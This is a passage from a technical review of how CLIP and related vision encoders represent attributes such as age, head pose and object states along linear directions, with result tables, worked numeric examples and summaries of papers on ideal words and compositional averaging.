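| Head yaw (BIWI) | ±75° | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| Head roll (BIWI) | ±45° | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.51 |

Pitch is the angle of a nod, yaw the angle of a turn to the side, and roll the angle of a tilt towards a shoulder. Recency is the decade the photograph dates from.

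On age, aesthetics and recency, the best CLIP encoder beats all four encoders trained without captions. The two groups perform almost equally well on crowd counts. DINOv2 does much better than CLIP on yaw and roll.

Small differences between rows are not meaningful, because ρ depends on the range of values in a dataset. Adience includes small children, who are easy to tell from pensioners, while UTKFace here contains only adults up to 60. This probably explains some of the gap between the two age scores. The head-pose results are also weaker evidence than 4,531 test images would normally provide, because those images come from only six videos.

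### Missing from the embedding, or not along a line

A low score can mean that the embedding lacks the attribute or that it holds the attribute in a form that no single direction can read. To separate the two, Sonthalia and colleagues compared each axis with three reference points:

- An untrained encoder has random weights. An axis fitted to its embeddings measures how much simple image features give away without any learning.
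- A nonlinear regressor is a small two-layer neural network that replaces the straight axis and reads the same frozen embedding.
- A fine-tuned encoder is one whose own weights continue to train on the labelled images.

If the nonlinear regressor does no better than the axis, any information the embedding holds about the attribute probably lies along a line. If it does much better, the embedding encodes the attribute nonlinearly. For example, one entry of the embedding might rise when long-haired people turn right and fall when short-haired people do. No single direction would then rank everyone correctly, but a network that took hair length into account could. If both readouts fail and the fine-tuned encoder succeeds, the photographs show the attribute, but the original embedding probably does not retain it.

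These are the averages over all seven encoders:

| Attribute | Untrained encoder | Rank axis | Nonlinear regressor | Fine-tuned encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age (UTKFace) | 0.20 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Age (Adience) | 0.27 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Yaw | 0.08 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.97 |
| Roll | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.86 |

For age, the axis captures nearly all the information that the other methods recover. For yaw, the nonlinear regressor adds 0.16, so part of the information is in the embedding but not along a line. The gap between the nonlinear regressor and the fine-tuned encoder is larger, at 0.37. For roll, that gap is 0.53, which suggests that most of the information is missing from the embedding.

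Yaw results differ widely between the CLIP encoders, which the average does not show. The nonlinear regressor raises the result from 0.12 to 0.53 for ResNet50 and from 0.44 to 0.70 for ConvNeXt-L, so both embeddings contain much more information about yaw than a straight axis can recover. For ViT-B/32, the regressor does no better than the axis (0.33 compared with 0.36).

Sonthalia and colleagues call the nonlinear and fine-tuned scores upper bounds, but these scores depend on how well the models were trained. A two-layer network can approximate a straight axis, so with ideal training it should score at least as high. Yet on pitch it scored 0.51 with the ViT-B/32 trained without captions, while the axis scored 0.67. Fine-tuning CLIP's ResNet50 on the 300 training images of ShanghaiTech-A gave 0.51, well below the axis's 0.76. A low nonlinear score is therefore weaker evidence that an embedding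 lacks a property than a high score is that the embedding contains it.

Even before training, with random weights, the three CLIP networks reach 0.40 to 0.45 on pitch, perhaps because a lowered head shows more hair and less skin. On roll, training can lower the score. ConvNeXtV2, one of the encoders trained without captions, fell from 0.55 before training to 0.30 after it.

### Left and right

Mirroring a photograph reverses yaw and roll but not pitch. A head turned 30° to the left becomes a head turned 30° to the right, while a raised head stays raised. An embedding that changed little under mirroring could therefore capture how far a head has turned but not in which direction. For five heads at −60°, −30°, 0°, 30° and 60°, a score that grew with the size of the turn would have a ρ of zero with the signed angle.

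Some of the regressions were also trained on mirrored copies of the images, which would harm training if the copies kept their original yaw labels. This is unlikely to explain the low scores, because every fine-tuned encoder was trained on mirrored images too, and they still averaged 0.97 on yaw.

Mostajabdaveh and Zhou (2026), in *Discarded or Unreachable?*, give a way to isolate the part of an embedding that matters here. Let z(I) be the embedding of an image and z(FI) the embedding of its mirror image. Define

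z⁻ = ½ (z(I) − z(FI))

For any weight vector w, the two images' scores then differ by 2 w·z⁻, so a linear readout can distinguish an image from its mirror image only through z⁻.

They tested this on photographs of two objects, one to the left or right of the other. With CLIP ViT-B/16, a probe on the whole embedding identified the side 67% of the time, while a probe on z⁻ alone did so 77% of the time. Using z⁻ alone raised accuracy for all ten encoders they tried, by a median of 14 points. The rest of the embedding cannot help with this task and seems to make the probe less accurate.

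These photographs test the positions of objects, not the direction of a face, but the same method would apply to yaw. Fitting an axis to z⁻ would show whether the direction of the turn is recoverable, and fitting one to the size of the turn would show whether CLIP encodes at least how far the face is turned. The z⁻ test uses two embeddings per photograph, so success would not mean that the ordinary embedding has a good yaw axis.

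### Is variety in the training data the explanation?

Sonthalia and colleagues suggest that an attribute is easier to rank when the training data vary more in it, but they did not measure that variety. The results for head angles seem to conflict with this idea. Web photographs surely show many heads turned to either side, probably more than heads tipped far up or down, yet CLIP ranks pitch much better than yaw.

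The general idea has some experimental support. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, trained networks from scratch on images that combined two attributes, such as colour and shape. More images of the same combinations did not help the networks recognise new combinations, but more attribute values and more combinations did. With enough diversity, each image's embedding became a sum of vectors, one for each attribute value. However, these networks received labels for both attributes with every image, whereas CLIP learns from captions, which seldom mention the direction of a head.

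The captions may therefore matter more than the images. People write captions with phrases such as "elderly man", "huge crowd" and "vintage photo". Even when a caption includes "looking left", the phrase can mean the viewer's left or the sitter's. In the digit experiment by Schrodi and colleagues, changing the captions changed what the embeddings represented, although the images stayed the same. This account would also explain why DINOv2, which is trained without captions, does worse than CLIP on age and better on yaw.

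Another possibility is that training teaches encoders to ignore pose. In *PoseBench*, Yeasmin, Wyatt and Lian (2026) note that many training methods reward a model for giving similar outputs when an object's pose changes. They compared 31 models by whether an object in similar poses has similar features, and found that sensitivity to pose was widespread but uneven. Model size did not predict sensitivity. For example, DINOv3-Small, with 21 million parameters, scored higher than DINOv2-Giant, with 1.1 billion, on real photographs. But a general tendency to ignore pose would not explain CLIP's high score on pitch.

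Framing probably also contributes. *Do Foundation Models Know Geometry?* (Shkolnikov, 2026) fitted linear probes to the same head-pose collection and reported R², the share of the variation in each angle that a probe explains. For SigLIP 2, which also learned from captions, R² was 0.90 for pitch, 0.39 for yaw and 0.08 for roll, so the angles ranked in the same order as for CLIP. On tightly cropped household objects, however, it was 0.62 for pitch, 0.78 for yaw and 0.71 for roll. SigLIP 2 can therefore encode sideways rotation in some images, even though it does so poorly for heads.

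In the head-pose videos the face fills only part of the frame, and Shkolnikov's probes used an average over all the image patches. Letting the probe learn which patches to weight raised DINOv2's R² for roll from 0.05 to 0.78. Shkolnikov used the test images to decide when to stop training, so the 0.78 is somewhat optimistic, but that probably doesn't explain such a large gain.

### Axes from a few images

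Regression on the full set of labelled photographs is often unnecessary. On Adience, about 1,000 of the more than 11,000 training images closed 95% of the gap between the untrained encoder and the full regression. To do the same on AVA, the two CLIP encoders needed roughly 8,000 and 16,000 of some 230,000 images.

Two images can be enough if they come from opposite ends of the scale. Take one photograph of a very young person, with embedding z_l, and one of a very old person, with embedding z_h. The axis is

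v = (z_h − z_l) / |z_h − z_l|

A new face's score is its dot product with the old example minus its dot product with the young one, divided by a constant. On Adience, an axis built from such extreme examples averaged about 0.75. Regression trained on equally few labelled images was close to zero, and it did not clearly outperform this axis until it had about 1,000 training images.

Comparing people of very different ages brings v closer to the true age axis. Suppose that each year of age moves an embedding by 0.01 along that axis, and that two photographs typically differ by 0.8 in unrelated ways, such as lighting and identity. For two people 70 years apart, the age difference contributes 0.7, and v has a cosine of 0.66 with the true axis. For two people five years apart, the cosine is only 0.06. Averaging ten photographs at each end reduces the unrelated difference to about 0.25 and raises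 the cosine for the extreme groups to 0.94.

Sonthalia and colleagues used the labels to pick the extreme examples, although the calculation itself did not require exact ages. They suggest that a user could find such examples through a web search. However, search results for "elderly person" and "child" might also differ in setting and style, and the axis would then partly reflect those differences rather than age alone.

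### Axes from text

A text prompt can also supply the axis without any images. Sonthalia and colleagues tried 500 single prompts written by a GPT model and 100 pairs describing opposite extremes. For a pair, the axis is the difference between the two text embeddings. The table compares single prompts and pairs with regression on images, averaged over the three CLIP encoders.

| Attribute (dataset) | One prompt | Difference of two prompts | Regression on images |
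|---|---|---|---|
| Age (UTKFace) | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| Age (Adience) | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Crowd count (UCF-QNRF) | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.87 |
| Crowd count (ShanghaiTech-A) | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| Crowd count (ShanghaiTech-B) | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.88 |
| Aesthetics (AVA) | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.72 |
| Aesthetics (KonIQ-10k) | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.82 |
| Recency | 0.19 | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| Pitch | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.89 |
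| Yaw | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.31 |
| Roll | −0.07 | −0.01 | 0.06 |

Text prompts score lower than regression on every attribute. The best text axis for age on Adience performs about as well as an axis from two well-chosen photographs. For recency, text prompts reach little more than half of regression's score, so CLIP's image embeddings capture the order of the decades much better than these prompts indicate.

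Using two prompts usually helps because text embeddings share a large component, and subtracting one embedding from the other cancels it. With a single prompt, this component adds a different amount to each image's score, which disturbs the order. *Do Vision-Language Models Agree on the Affective Qualities of Shape?* (2026), which builds similar axes from opposite words, gives this cancellation as the reason for subtracting.

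Crowds are the main exception. One reason may be that these collections contain hardly any empty places, the opposite of a crowd, so the second prompt adds a distinction that has little to do with the number of people. The search also covered five times as many single prompts as pairs.

### Moving an axis to new photographs

An axis that really represents age should also work on a different collection of faces. Sonthalia and colleagues fitted axes on one dataset and tested them on others with the same attribute.

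| Fitted on | Tested on | ρ | ρ of the test set's own axis | Cosine between the two axes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace | Adience | 0.55 | 0.91 | 0.36 |
| Adience | UTKFace | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.36 |
| UCF-QNRF | ShanghaiTech-A | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| UCF-QNRF | ShanghaiTech-B | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.26 |
| ShanghaiTech-A | UCF-QNRF | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.54 |
| ShanghaiTech-A | ShanghaiTech-B | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.31 |
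| ShanghaiTech-B | UCF-QNRF | 0.41 | 0.87 | 0.26 |
| ShanghaiTech-B | ShanghaiTech-A | 0.39 | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| AVA | KonIQ-10k | 0.45 | 0.79 | 0.29 |
| KonIQ-10k | AVA | 0.28 | 0.70 | 0.29 |

The axis from UCF-QNRF orders ShanghaiTech-A better than ShanghaiTech-A's own axis does, probably because it was trained on four times as many images. Sonthalia and colleagues attribute the uneven transfer between the age datasets to differences in quality. Another possible explanation is that the UTKFace axis was trained without images of children, while the Adience axis was trained on images of both children and adults.

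They take the results as a sign of "universal" axes that each dataset captures imperfectly. A cosine of 0.36 is far higher than that of two random directions in such a space, which is usually below 0.1 in magnitude. But it still corresponds to an angle of 69°, so much of each age axis is specific to its dataset.

An axis can also correlate substantially with an unrelated attribute. The aesthetics axis from AVA orders ShanghaiTech-B by crowd size with a ρ of 0.49, higher than its score on the other aesthetics dataset. The crowd axis from UCF-QNRF orders the faces in Adience by age with a ρ of −0.39. A transferred score of 0.4 or 0.5 is therefore weak evidence for a shared attribute, while the scores of 0.68 for age and 0.82 for crowds are much stronger evidence.

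### Old faces and old buildings

All the age scores above are for faces. Wrinkles, grey hair and the proportions of a child's head look much the same from person to person, so one direction can plausibly capture them. That direction follows apparent age, since a photograph shows only how old someone looks. For a building, "old" may mean that it was built long ago or that it is in poor repair, and a well-kept medieval church can look less worn than a neglected house from 1970.

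For *Beyond Memorization* (2025), Szu-Tu, Wu and colleagues collected 55,546 photographs of buildings from 157 countries, built between 1001 and 2024. Estimating the construction year by text matching with CLIP gave an average error of 78 years. The error was about 40 years for two systems that use CLIP's encoders and were trained on these photographs, and 49 years for an ordinary Vision Transformer trained on the same photographs. CLIP's embeddings evidently help with dating buildings, but the trained systems are more complex than a straight axis, and an error in years cannot be compared with a rank correlation.

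The recency scores concern the age of the photograph itself. Film colours and printing may indicate the decade even when the subject doesn't, and the untrained CLIP networks already score 0.30 to 0.43.

The success with faces therefore does not explain the high score for the adjective "old" in the pooled MIT-States test, where the word applied to dozens of kinds of object. Sorting Szu-Tu and colleagues' photographs of buildings along the axis fitted to faces would directly test whether CLIP has a common direction for age. A ρ near zero would mean that the face axis captures signs of human ageing rather than oldness in general.

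## Attribute vectors obtained by averaging embeddings

A direction for age that worked for buildings as well as faces would be an example of linear factorization, in which an embedding is the sum of one vector per concept. If embeddings had exactly this structure, changing "dry" to "wet" would shift an embedding by the same vector whether the subject was a dog or a road, and averaging could find that vector without training. In practice, the average embedding of a set of photographs also reflects whatever else the photographs have in common.

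### Ideal words

Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, studied the text embeddings of phrases that combine an attribute a with an object o. These embeddings factorize linearly if there are vectors such that

u(a, o) = u₀ + u_a + u_o

for every combination. Equivalently, the difference between two embeddings must depend only on the words that differ, so "wet dog" minus "dry dog" equals "wet road" minus "dry road".

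The formula does not determine the vectors uniquely, because adding the same vector to every attribute vector and subtracting it from every object vector leaves the sums unchanged. Trager and colleagues therefore require the attribute vectors to sum to zero, and the object vectors too, and call the resulting vectors ideal words. The ideal word for "wet" describes how wet things differ from the average over the listed attributes, so it changes if the list changes.

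Real embeddings never fit the formula exactly. The additive approximation with the smallest total squared error comes from simple averages:

- u₀ is the average over all combinations.
- u_a is the average over the combinations that contain attribute a, minus u₀.
- u_o is the average over the combinations that contain object o, minus u₀.

An ideal word differs from the embedding of the word by itself. In "green house", for example, the noun affects the meaning of "green". Averaging the embeddings of phrases such as "green bike" and "green house" over many objects gives a vector for the colour. When Trager and colleagues gave the image generator Stable Diffusion the sum of the ideal words for "green" and "house", it produced images of green-coloured houses.

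### The averages worked out for four points

Suppose that the first coordinate represents wetness and the second the object:

- wet road (3, 2)
- dry road (1, 2)
- wet dog (3, 0)
- dry dog (1, 0)

The overall average is u₀ = (2, 1). The two wet points average (3, 1), and subtracting u₀ gives u_wet = (1, 0). The same calculation gives u_dry = (−1, 0), u_road = (0, 1) and u_dog = (0, −1). Adding u₀ to the vectors for a point's two attributes reproduces each of the four points exactly. For the wet road, (2, 1) + (1, 0) + (0, 1) = (3, 2).

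If the wet dog moves to (3, 1), wetness shifts a road by (2, 0) but a dog by (2, 1), so no set of vectors can fit all four points. The averages become u₀ = (2, 1.25), u_wet = (1, 0.25), u_dry = (−1, −0.25), u_road = (0, 0.75) and u_dog = (0, −0.75).

| | Actual point | Sum of the vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Wet road | (3, 2) | (3, 2.25) |
| Dry road | (1, 2) | (1, 1.75) |
| Wet dog | (3, 1) | (3, 0.75) |
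| Dry dog | (1, 0) | (1, 0.25) |

Each sum is 0.25 away from its point, so the total squared error is 4 × 0.25² = 0.25. The four points have a total squared distance of 6.75 from their average, so the additive approximation explains 1 − 0.25/6.75, or 96%, of the variation. The vector for "wet" now also points slightly towards roads, although only one of the dog points moved.

### Independence given the image

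CLIP's training treats the probability of a phrase, given an image with embedding z, as proportional to exp(u·z), leaving out the temperature. If the phrase embeddings are sums, this becomes

exp(u₀·z) · exp(u_a·z) · exp(u_o·z)

The attribute and the object contribute separate factors, so they are statistically independent given the image. Trager and colleagues also prove the converse, that the phrase embeddings must be additive if attribute and object are independent given every image. The proof assumes that the image embeddings span the whole space.

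This condition can hold even if dogs are wet less often than roads overall. It requires only that learning what the object is tells someone who has seen the photograph nothing more about wetness. A blurry photograph of an animal that could be a small elephant or a large dog breaks the condition, because learning that the animal is an elephant makes "small" more likely. Size words probably break it more often than colour words.

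Trager and colleagues show that the additive approximations give the same label as the original embeddings if the most probable attribute for an image does not depend on which object one assumes, and the most probable object does not depend on which attribute one assumes. This condition is weaker than full independence.

### Classifying photographs with ideal words

Trager and colleagues tested ideal words as prompts for CLIP ViT-L/14 on MIT-States and on UT-Zappos, a collection of shoe photographs labelled by material and shoe type. They compared three sets of text vectors. The first came from one prompt for every attribute-object pair, such as "an image of a wet dog". The second came from separate prompts for each attribute ("image of a wet object") and each object. The third consisted of the ideal words calculated from the first set.

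| Collection | Text vectors | Pair correct | Attribute correct | Object correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT-States | All pairs | 7.7% | 16.2% | 47.8% |
| MIT-States | Separate prompts | 10.0% | 19.3% | 49.3% |
| MIT-States | Ideal words | 11.5% | 21.4% | 50.8% |
| UT-Zappos | All pairs | 12.4% | 17.1% | 55.7% |
| UT-Zappos | Separate prompts | 8.4% | 10.3% | 51.0% |
| UT-Zappos | Ideal words | 10.8% | 19.2% | 55.3% |

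On MIT-States, 360 ideal words (115 attributes and 245 objects) score higher than the full list of 28,175 pair prompts, even though they only approximate those prompts. This is probably because most of the pairs make no sense, and with so many candidates, a meaningless phrase will often happen to have the highest similarity to the photograph. Averaging each adjective over 245 nouns reduces the effect of these chance matches. On UT-Zappos, which has only 192 pairs, the full list identifies more pairs correctly than the ideal words do.

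Averaging can also remove an unwanted association. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, hair colour is correlated with gender. With ordinary prompts for blond and dark hair, CLIP's accuracy was 87.6% overall but 72.8% in the worst of the four groups formed by hair colour and gender. Trager and colleagues added phrases such as "A photo of a male" and "A photo of a female" to each hair prompt and averaged the resulting embeddings. Both hair vectors then contained the same mixture of gender phrases, which largely cancels when CLIP compares the two vectors. Accuracy in the worst group rose to 83.9%, while overall accuracy fell to 85.5%.

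Additive structure in text embeddings is weak evidence that image embeddings are additive too, because "wet dog" and "wet road" share a word. *Compositional Structures in Neural Embedding and Interaction Decompositions* (2024) reports that embeddings can be roughly additive even before training when the factors match the text's tokens. For other factors, the additive structure appeared only with training. Photographs of wet things share no such token, so image embeddings need to be tested separately.

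### Averaging photographs

Berasi, Farina and colleagues (2025), in *Not Only Text*, extended the method to image embeddings. The phrase "a red car" describes a red car and nothing else, but a photograph of one may also show a driver, a road and a blue sky. Some combinations, such as a blue apple, may have no photographs at all. The method takes both problems into account, as well as the fact that CLIP's embeddings lie on a sphere:

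1. Find the point μ on the sphere with the smallest average squared angle to the image embeddings.
2. Map every embedding onto the flat space that touches the sphere at μ. The mapped vector points from μ towards the embedding, and its length is the angle between them.
3. Average the mapped photographs of each attribute–object pair, giving more weight to those that CLIP matches well with the pair's prompt.
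4. For each attribute, average the results over all the pairs that have photographs. Do the same for each object.
5. To represent a pair, including one without photographs, add its attribute and object vectors and map the sum back to the sphere.

For a typical photograph, the mapping differs little from an ordinary projection onto the flat space, although Berasi and colleagues argue that simple linear averages are not enough for images because they ignore the shape of the sphere. MIT-States embeddings lie 0.78 radians, or about 45°, from their average direction. The mapping gives such an embedding a length of 0.78, compared with sin 0.78 = 0.70 for the projection.

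*Compositionality with Primitives* (2026) compares test images with the attribute and object vectors separately in the flat space, without first combining them into pairs. This is still a linear readout because the attribute vectors are at right angles to μ. For any one image, the mapping therefore multiplies all the attribute scores by the same positive number, so the highest-scoring attribute stays the same.

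The supplement to *Not Only Text* (2025) compares the averaged image vectors with ordinary text prompts, allowing only pairs that occur in each collection:

| Collection | Vectors | Attribute correct | Object correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| UT-Zappos | Text prompts | 24.1% | 58.3% |
| UT-Zappos | Image averages, equal weights | 36.2% | 63.8% |
| UT-Zappos | Image averages, weighted by CLIP | 36.3% | 64.1% |
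| MIT-States | Text prompts | 33.0% | 52.1% |
| MIT-States | Image averages, equal weights | 27.7% | 44.3% |
| MIT-States | Image averages, weighted by CLIP | 28.1% | 45.3% |

Averages of labelled photographs identify shoe materials much better than text prompts do, but they are worse at identifying the states in MIT-States. The embeddings of the shoe photographs are more alike, with an average angle of 0.49 radians from their centre, so their averages contain less noise. The MIT-States labels come from unchecked search results, and fewer than a tenth of the possible state-object pairs have photographs. Weighting the photographs by their match with the prompt hardly helps in either collection.

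The text prompts identify 33.0% of MIT-States attributes here, compared with 16.2% for the pair prompts used by Trager and colleagues, although both groups used CLIP ViT-L/14 and the same wording. The shorter list of candidates here probably explains most of the difference.

### What missing combinations do to an average

Suppose the original four-point example has no photographs of wet dogs. The only wet point is then the road at (3, 2), while the dry points still average (1, 1). Their difference is (2, 1) instead of (2, 0), so the supposed wetness direction points partly towards roads. Berasi and colleagues' steps, applied in flat space, give a predicted wet dog at (2.33, 0.67), although the true point is (3, 0).

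The remaining three points are enough to locate the wet dog exactly. Wet road minus dry road is (2, 0), and adding this to the dry dog gives (3, 0). The error comes from averaging over unequal sets of objects, and fitting all the vectors together by least squares would avoid it.

Uselis and colleagues show that for k concepts with n values each, such a fit needs only 1 + k(n − 1) well-chosen combinations to determine every vector, up to the shifts that centring removes. By the same reasoning, 115 adjectives and 245 nouns need 359 pairs, provided that the pairs link all the adjectives and nouns together. MIT-States has 1,962 pairs. However, these counts assume perfectly additive embeddings, and with real photographs, errors would build up along long chains of differences.

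Images generated from the averaged vectors show that the vectors capture such associations in practice. The supplement to *Not Only Text* reports that the vector for "inflated" was linked to round objects and the vector for "boat" to water.

### Why stable transfer requires right angles

Averaging works best if an image's embedding is the sum of its concept vectors and the vectors for different concepts are at right angles. Uselis and colleagues proved that linear probes can transfer perfectly and stably to unseen combinations of concepts only if embeddings have both properties. Perfect transfer means that probes trained on some combinations recognise every concept in all combinations. Stability means that the probes give identical probabilities whichever permitted combinations they were trained on.

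The theorem assumes that every concept has two values, that each combination has a single fixed embedding, and that training uses gradient descent on the usual logistic loss. For k concepts, the permitted training sets are either all sets of 2^(k−1) + 1 combinations, or all sets that consist of one combination and the k others that differ from it in exactly one concept. With two concepts, such as wet or dry and dog or road, both rules allow any three of the four combinations.

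The proof for this case goes as follows:

1. When a straight boundary can separate the classes, gradient descent turns the probe towards the boundary with the widest margin. If the probe is scaled so that the nearest points on either side score +1 and −1, a class with only one training example must have that example exactly on the margin.
2. Each of the four combinations is the only example of its wetness class in one of the training sets. Stability makes the probe the same for all the sets, so every wet combination scores exactly +1 and every dry one −1. By the same argument, the object probe gives every road +1 and every dog −1.
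3. The weight vector w of a widest-margin probe runs along the shortest line between the two classes. When the wet dog is the only wet example, this line ends at a point p on the segment between the dry dog and the dry road. When the dry dog is the only dry example, the line ends at a point q between the wet dog and the wet road.
4. The two lines have the same length and direction, so p + q = wet dog + dry dog. The object probe's scores for the two dogs add up to −2. The scores for p and q can add up to −2 only if neither point includes any share of a road. Therefore p is the dry dog and q is the wet dog.
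5. Wet dog minus dry dog is thus 2w/|w|². The same argument gives the same difference for roads, which makes the embeddings additive.
6. Changing the object leaves the wetness score unchanged, so w is at right angles to the difference between a dog and a road.

Without these properties, transfer can succeed while stability fails, as in the example with the displaced wet dog. The widest-margin probe for wetness has w = (0.8, 0.4) when it is trained on everything except the dry road, and it gives the dry road a score of −0.2. When it is trained on everything except the wet dog, it has w = (1, 0) and gives the dry road a score of −1. Both probes classify all four points correctly.

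Stability is thus a very strong requirement, and Uselis and colleagues call it an idealization. They also construct embeddings on which linear probes are perfectly accurate even though sums of concept vectors explain only 32% to 83% of the variation, so an attribute can be fully readable without linear factorization. The converse of the theorem holds under the same assumptions. If the embeddings are additive and the concept differences are at right angles, probes trained on any permitted set transfer perfectly and stably.

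The theorem also assumes a fixed encoder and varies only the probes' training data, so it does not imply that CLIP's own training produces additive embeddings. Whether it does has to be measured.

### How closely real encoders fit

Uselis and colleagues measured both properties in CLIP, SigLIP and DINO models on three collections designed to contain every combination of their concepts. PUG-Animal has 39,168 computer-generated images that combine 64 backgrounds, 68 animals, three sizes and three textures. The other two are dSprites, which shows simple coloured shapes, and MPI3D, which shows objects in front of a camera under controlled conditions.

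They first kept only the directions that linear probes for the concepts use, then rescaled the embeddings to have equal variance in every direction. They averaged the rescaled embeddings to get concept vectors and measured R², the share of the variation that sums of these vectors explain. Without rescaling, R² can be high because of one strong concept even when another is absent. In one of their constructed examples, the embeddings carried no information about the second of two concepts, but R² was 0.99 before rescaling and 0.56 after.

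| Measure | Trained encoders | Encoder with random weights |
|---|---|---|
| R² of the additive approximation | 0.4–0.6 | 0.12–0.42 |
| Similarity of directions within a concept | about 0.53–0.55 | not stated |
| Similarity of directions across concepts | about 0.09–0.12 | 0.32 on average |

The embeddings are partly additive. Every trained model had a higher R² than the random encoder on the same collection, although their ranges across collections overlap slightly. But a constructed example with one concept missing still reached 0.56, so values of 0.4 to 0.6 do not show that every concept is partly additive, and some may fit well while others fit badly.

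The similarities are absolute cosines between centred concept vectors, so the values for different concepts correspond to angles of about 83° to 85°. Two random directions in 768 dimensions would have an average absolute cosine of about 0.03. The vectors for different concepts are nearly perpendicular, but less so than random directions would be on average.

Part of the higher similarity within a concept is an artefact of centring. If a concept has two values, their centred vectors point in opposite directions and have an absolute cosine of 1. With three equally spaced values, the absolute cosine between any two is 0.5. Several concepts in these collections have only two or three values. Uselis and colleagues also found that continuous or ordered concepts usually need no more than four dimensions, and often no more than two. This fits the finding that a single axis can order faces by age.

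They then trained probes on 10% of the combinations and tested them on another 10%. In all three collections, models with a higher R² recognised the concepts in unseen combinations more accurately. The relationship held when they changed the share of combinations used for training, although it flattened once accuracy was close to its maximum. It also held when they used text prompts instead of probes on PUG-Animal and on ImageNet-AO, a collection of attribute–object pairs.

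This correlation is consistent with the theorem, but it doesn't show that additivity causes the better accuracy, since a better encoder could improve both. The three collections also suit averaging unusually well because no combination is missing and each image shows a single controlled scene, so the measurements cannot show how additive CLIP's embeddings are for wet dogs and wet roads in ordinary photographs.

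### When an average and a probe point the same way

With additive embeddings, the difference between the average wet embedding and the average dry one is

m_wet − m_dry = (u_wet − u_dry) + Σ_o [P(o | wet) − P(o | dry)] u_o

where P(o | wet) is the share of wet examples that show object o. The second term disappears if the wet and dry examples cover the same mix of objects. If the concept vectors are also at right angles, Uselis and colleagues show that the widest-margin probe has

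w = 2(u_wet − u_dry) / |u_wet − u_dry|²

and therefore points in exactly the same direction as the difference between the averages. In that case training cannot improve the direction.

When attributes are correlated, the difference between the averages can point away from the attribute's axis even if the averages classify every photograph correctly. In the original example, suppose that 90% of the wet photographs show roads and 90% of the dry ones show dogs. The averages are then (3, 1.8) and (1, 0.2), and their difference, (2, 1.6), is 39° from the wetness axis. Assigning each photograph to the nearer average still classifies all four combinations correctly, because roads and dogs are not far apart in this example.

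If the roads are at a height of 4 instead of 2, the difference between the averages becomes (2, 3.2), and using it to classify the photographs labels every wet dog dry and every dry road wet. Accuracy on photographs with the same 90% mix would still be 90%, which could easily be mistaken for success at reading wetness. A widest-margin probe depends on where the points lie, not how many there are, so it keeps w = (1, 0) and classifies everything correctly.

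Even with balanced examples, the difference between the averages can point in a different direction from a linear probe's weights if the concept vectors are not at right angles. Consider a dry dog at (0, 0), a wet dog at (2, 0), a dry road at (4, 2) and a wet road at (6, 2). These points are exactly additive, and the averages differ by (2, 0), which is the correct shift from dry to wet. But the boundary halfway between the averages, where the first coordinate equals 3, puts the wet dog on the dry side and the dry road on the wet side. A probe with w = (1, −2) and b = −1 gives both wet points a score of 1 and both dry points a score of −1. Its direction is 63° away from the difference between the averages because the shift from dog to road must not change its score.

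An average can thus describe correctly how wetness changes an embedding and still be a poor way to detect wetness. If the wet and dry embeddings both follow a bell-shaped distribution with the same covariance matrix Σ, the best linear readout is

w = Σ⁻¹(m_wet − m_dry)

Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ reduces the weight of directions in which photographs of the same class vary a lot, such as those that distinguish one object from another. Estimating Σ requires far more data than estimating an average, because Σ has about 295,000 distinct entries for 768-dimensional embeddings.

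BVM starts from class means, and holding the object fixed helps by removing the object term from them. To get one wetness vector for all objects, one could subtract the average dry embedding from the average wet embedding for each noun, then average the differences. Each object's own vector then cancels, no matter how unevenly the photographs are distributed. MIT-States suits this calculation because it includes pairs of opposite adjectives.

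## Lists of attribute words used as axes

Researchers can score an image against hundreds of attribute words at once and use the list of scores as a description, because text prompts do not need the labels that averaging photographs requires for every attribute. An image might score 21 for "ripe", 20 for "red" and 15 for "metallic". An entry does not necessarily measure the property it is named after, although the names make the list look easier to interpret than CLIP's own numbers.

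Gare, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names*, built such lists with the ResNet-50 version of CLIP, whose embeddings have 1,024 numbers. For an image embedding v and the text embedding t_j of word j, the entry is

s_j = 100 · cos(v, t_j)

One list combines 634 words from VAW, attribute phrases from LSA, and GPT-3's descriptions of ImageNet classes. The text encoder received each word or phrase alone, because adding the same class name to all of them would make their scores rise and fall together.

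### Overlapping axes

In an orthogonal basis, the vectors are at right angles. If they also have length 1, an embedding's dot product with each vector gives the amount of that vector in the embedding, and adding the vectors in those amounts restores the embedding. This doesn't generally work for attribute words, because their vectors need not be at right angles. Suppose "ripe" lies at (1, 0) and "red" at (0.8, 0.6), and an image also lies at (1, 0). Its similarities are 1 for "ripe" and 0.8 for "red", although it has no separate "red" component. Adding the two vectors in those amounts gives (1.64, 0.48) instead of (1, 0).

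CLIP gives even opposite words similar embeddings. In *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024) compared 71 adjectives from MIT-States with their antonyms and found an average cosine similarity of 0.72. The average was 0.87 between a word and the same word preceded by "not". Subtracting the average word embedding lowered these values to 0.14 and 0.61, still far from −1, the value for opposite directions. A high score for "wet" therefore means little until one subtracts the score for "dry".

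The photographs add a second source of correlation. If most of the ripe things in a collection are red, the scores for "ripe" and "red" can be correlated even when the two words' vectors are at right angles. The covariance of the two scores is proportional to t_iᵀΣt_j, where t_i and t_j are the words' vectors and Σ is the covariance matrix of the image embeddings.

Gare and colleagues measured the combined effect on ImageNet using mutual information, which is how much knowing one number reduces uncertainty about another. It was close to zero between the entries of CLIP's embedding and visibly higher between the 634 VAW scores. They describe the list as a change to named directions and say that it does not separate attributes into independent parts. *CHOQOLATE* (2026) addresses the same problem by trying to identify the groups of scores that rise together. Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues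 (2026), in *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings*, add that synonyms push the scores towards uniformly positive values, so a method detects too many concepts at once.

### The random-string control

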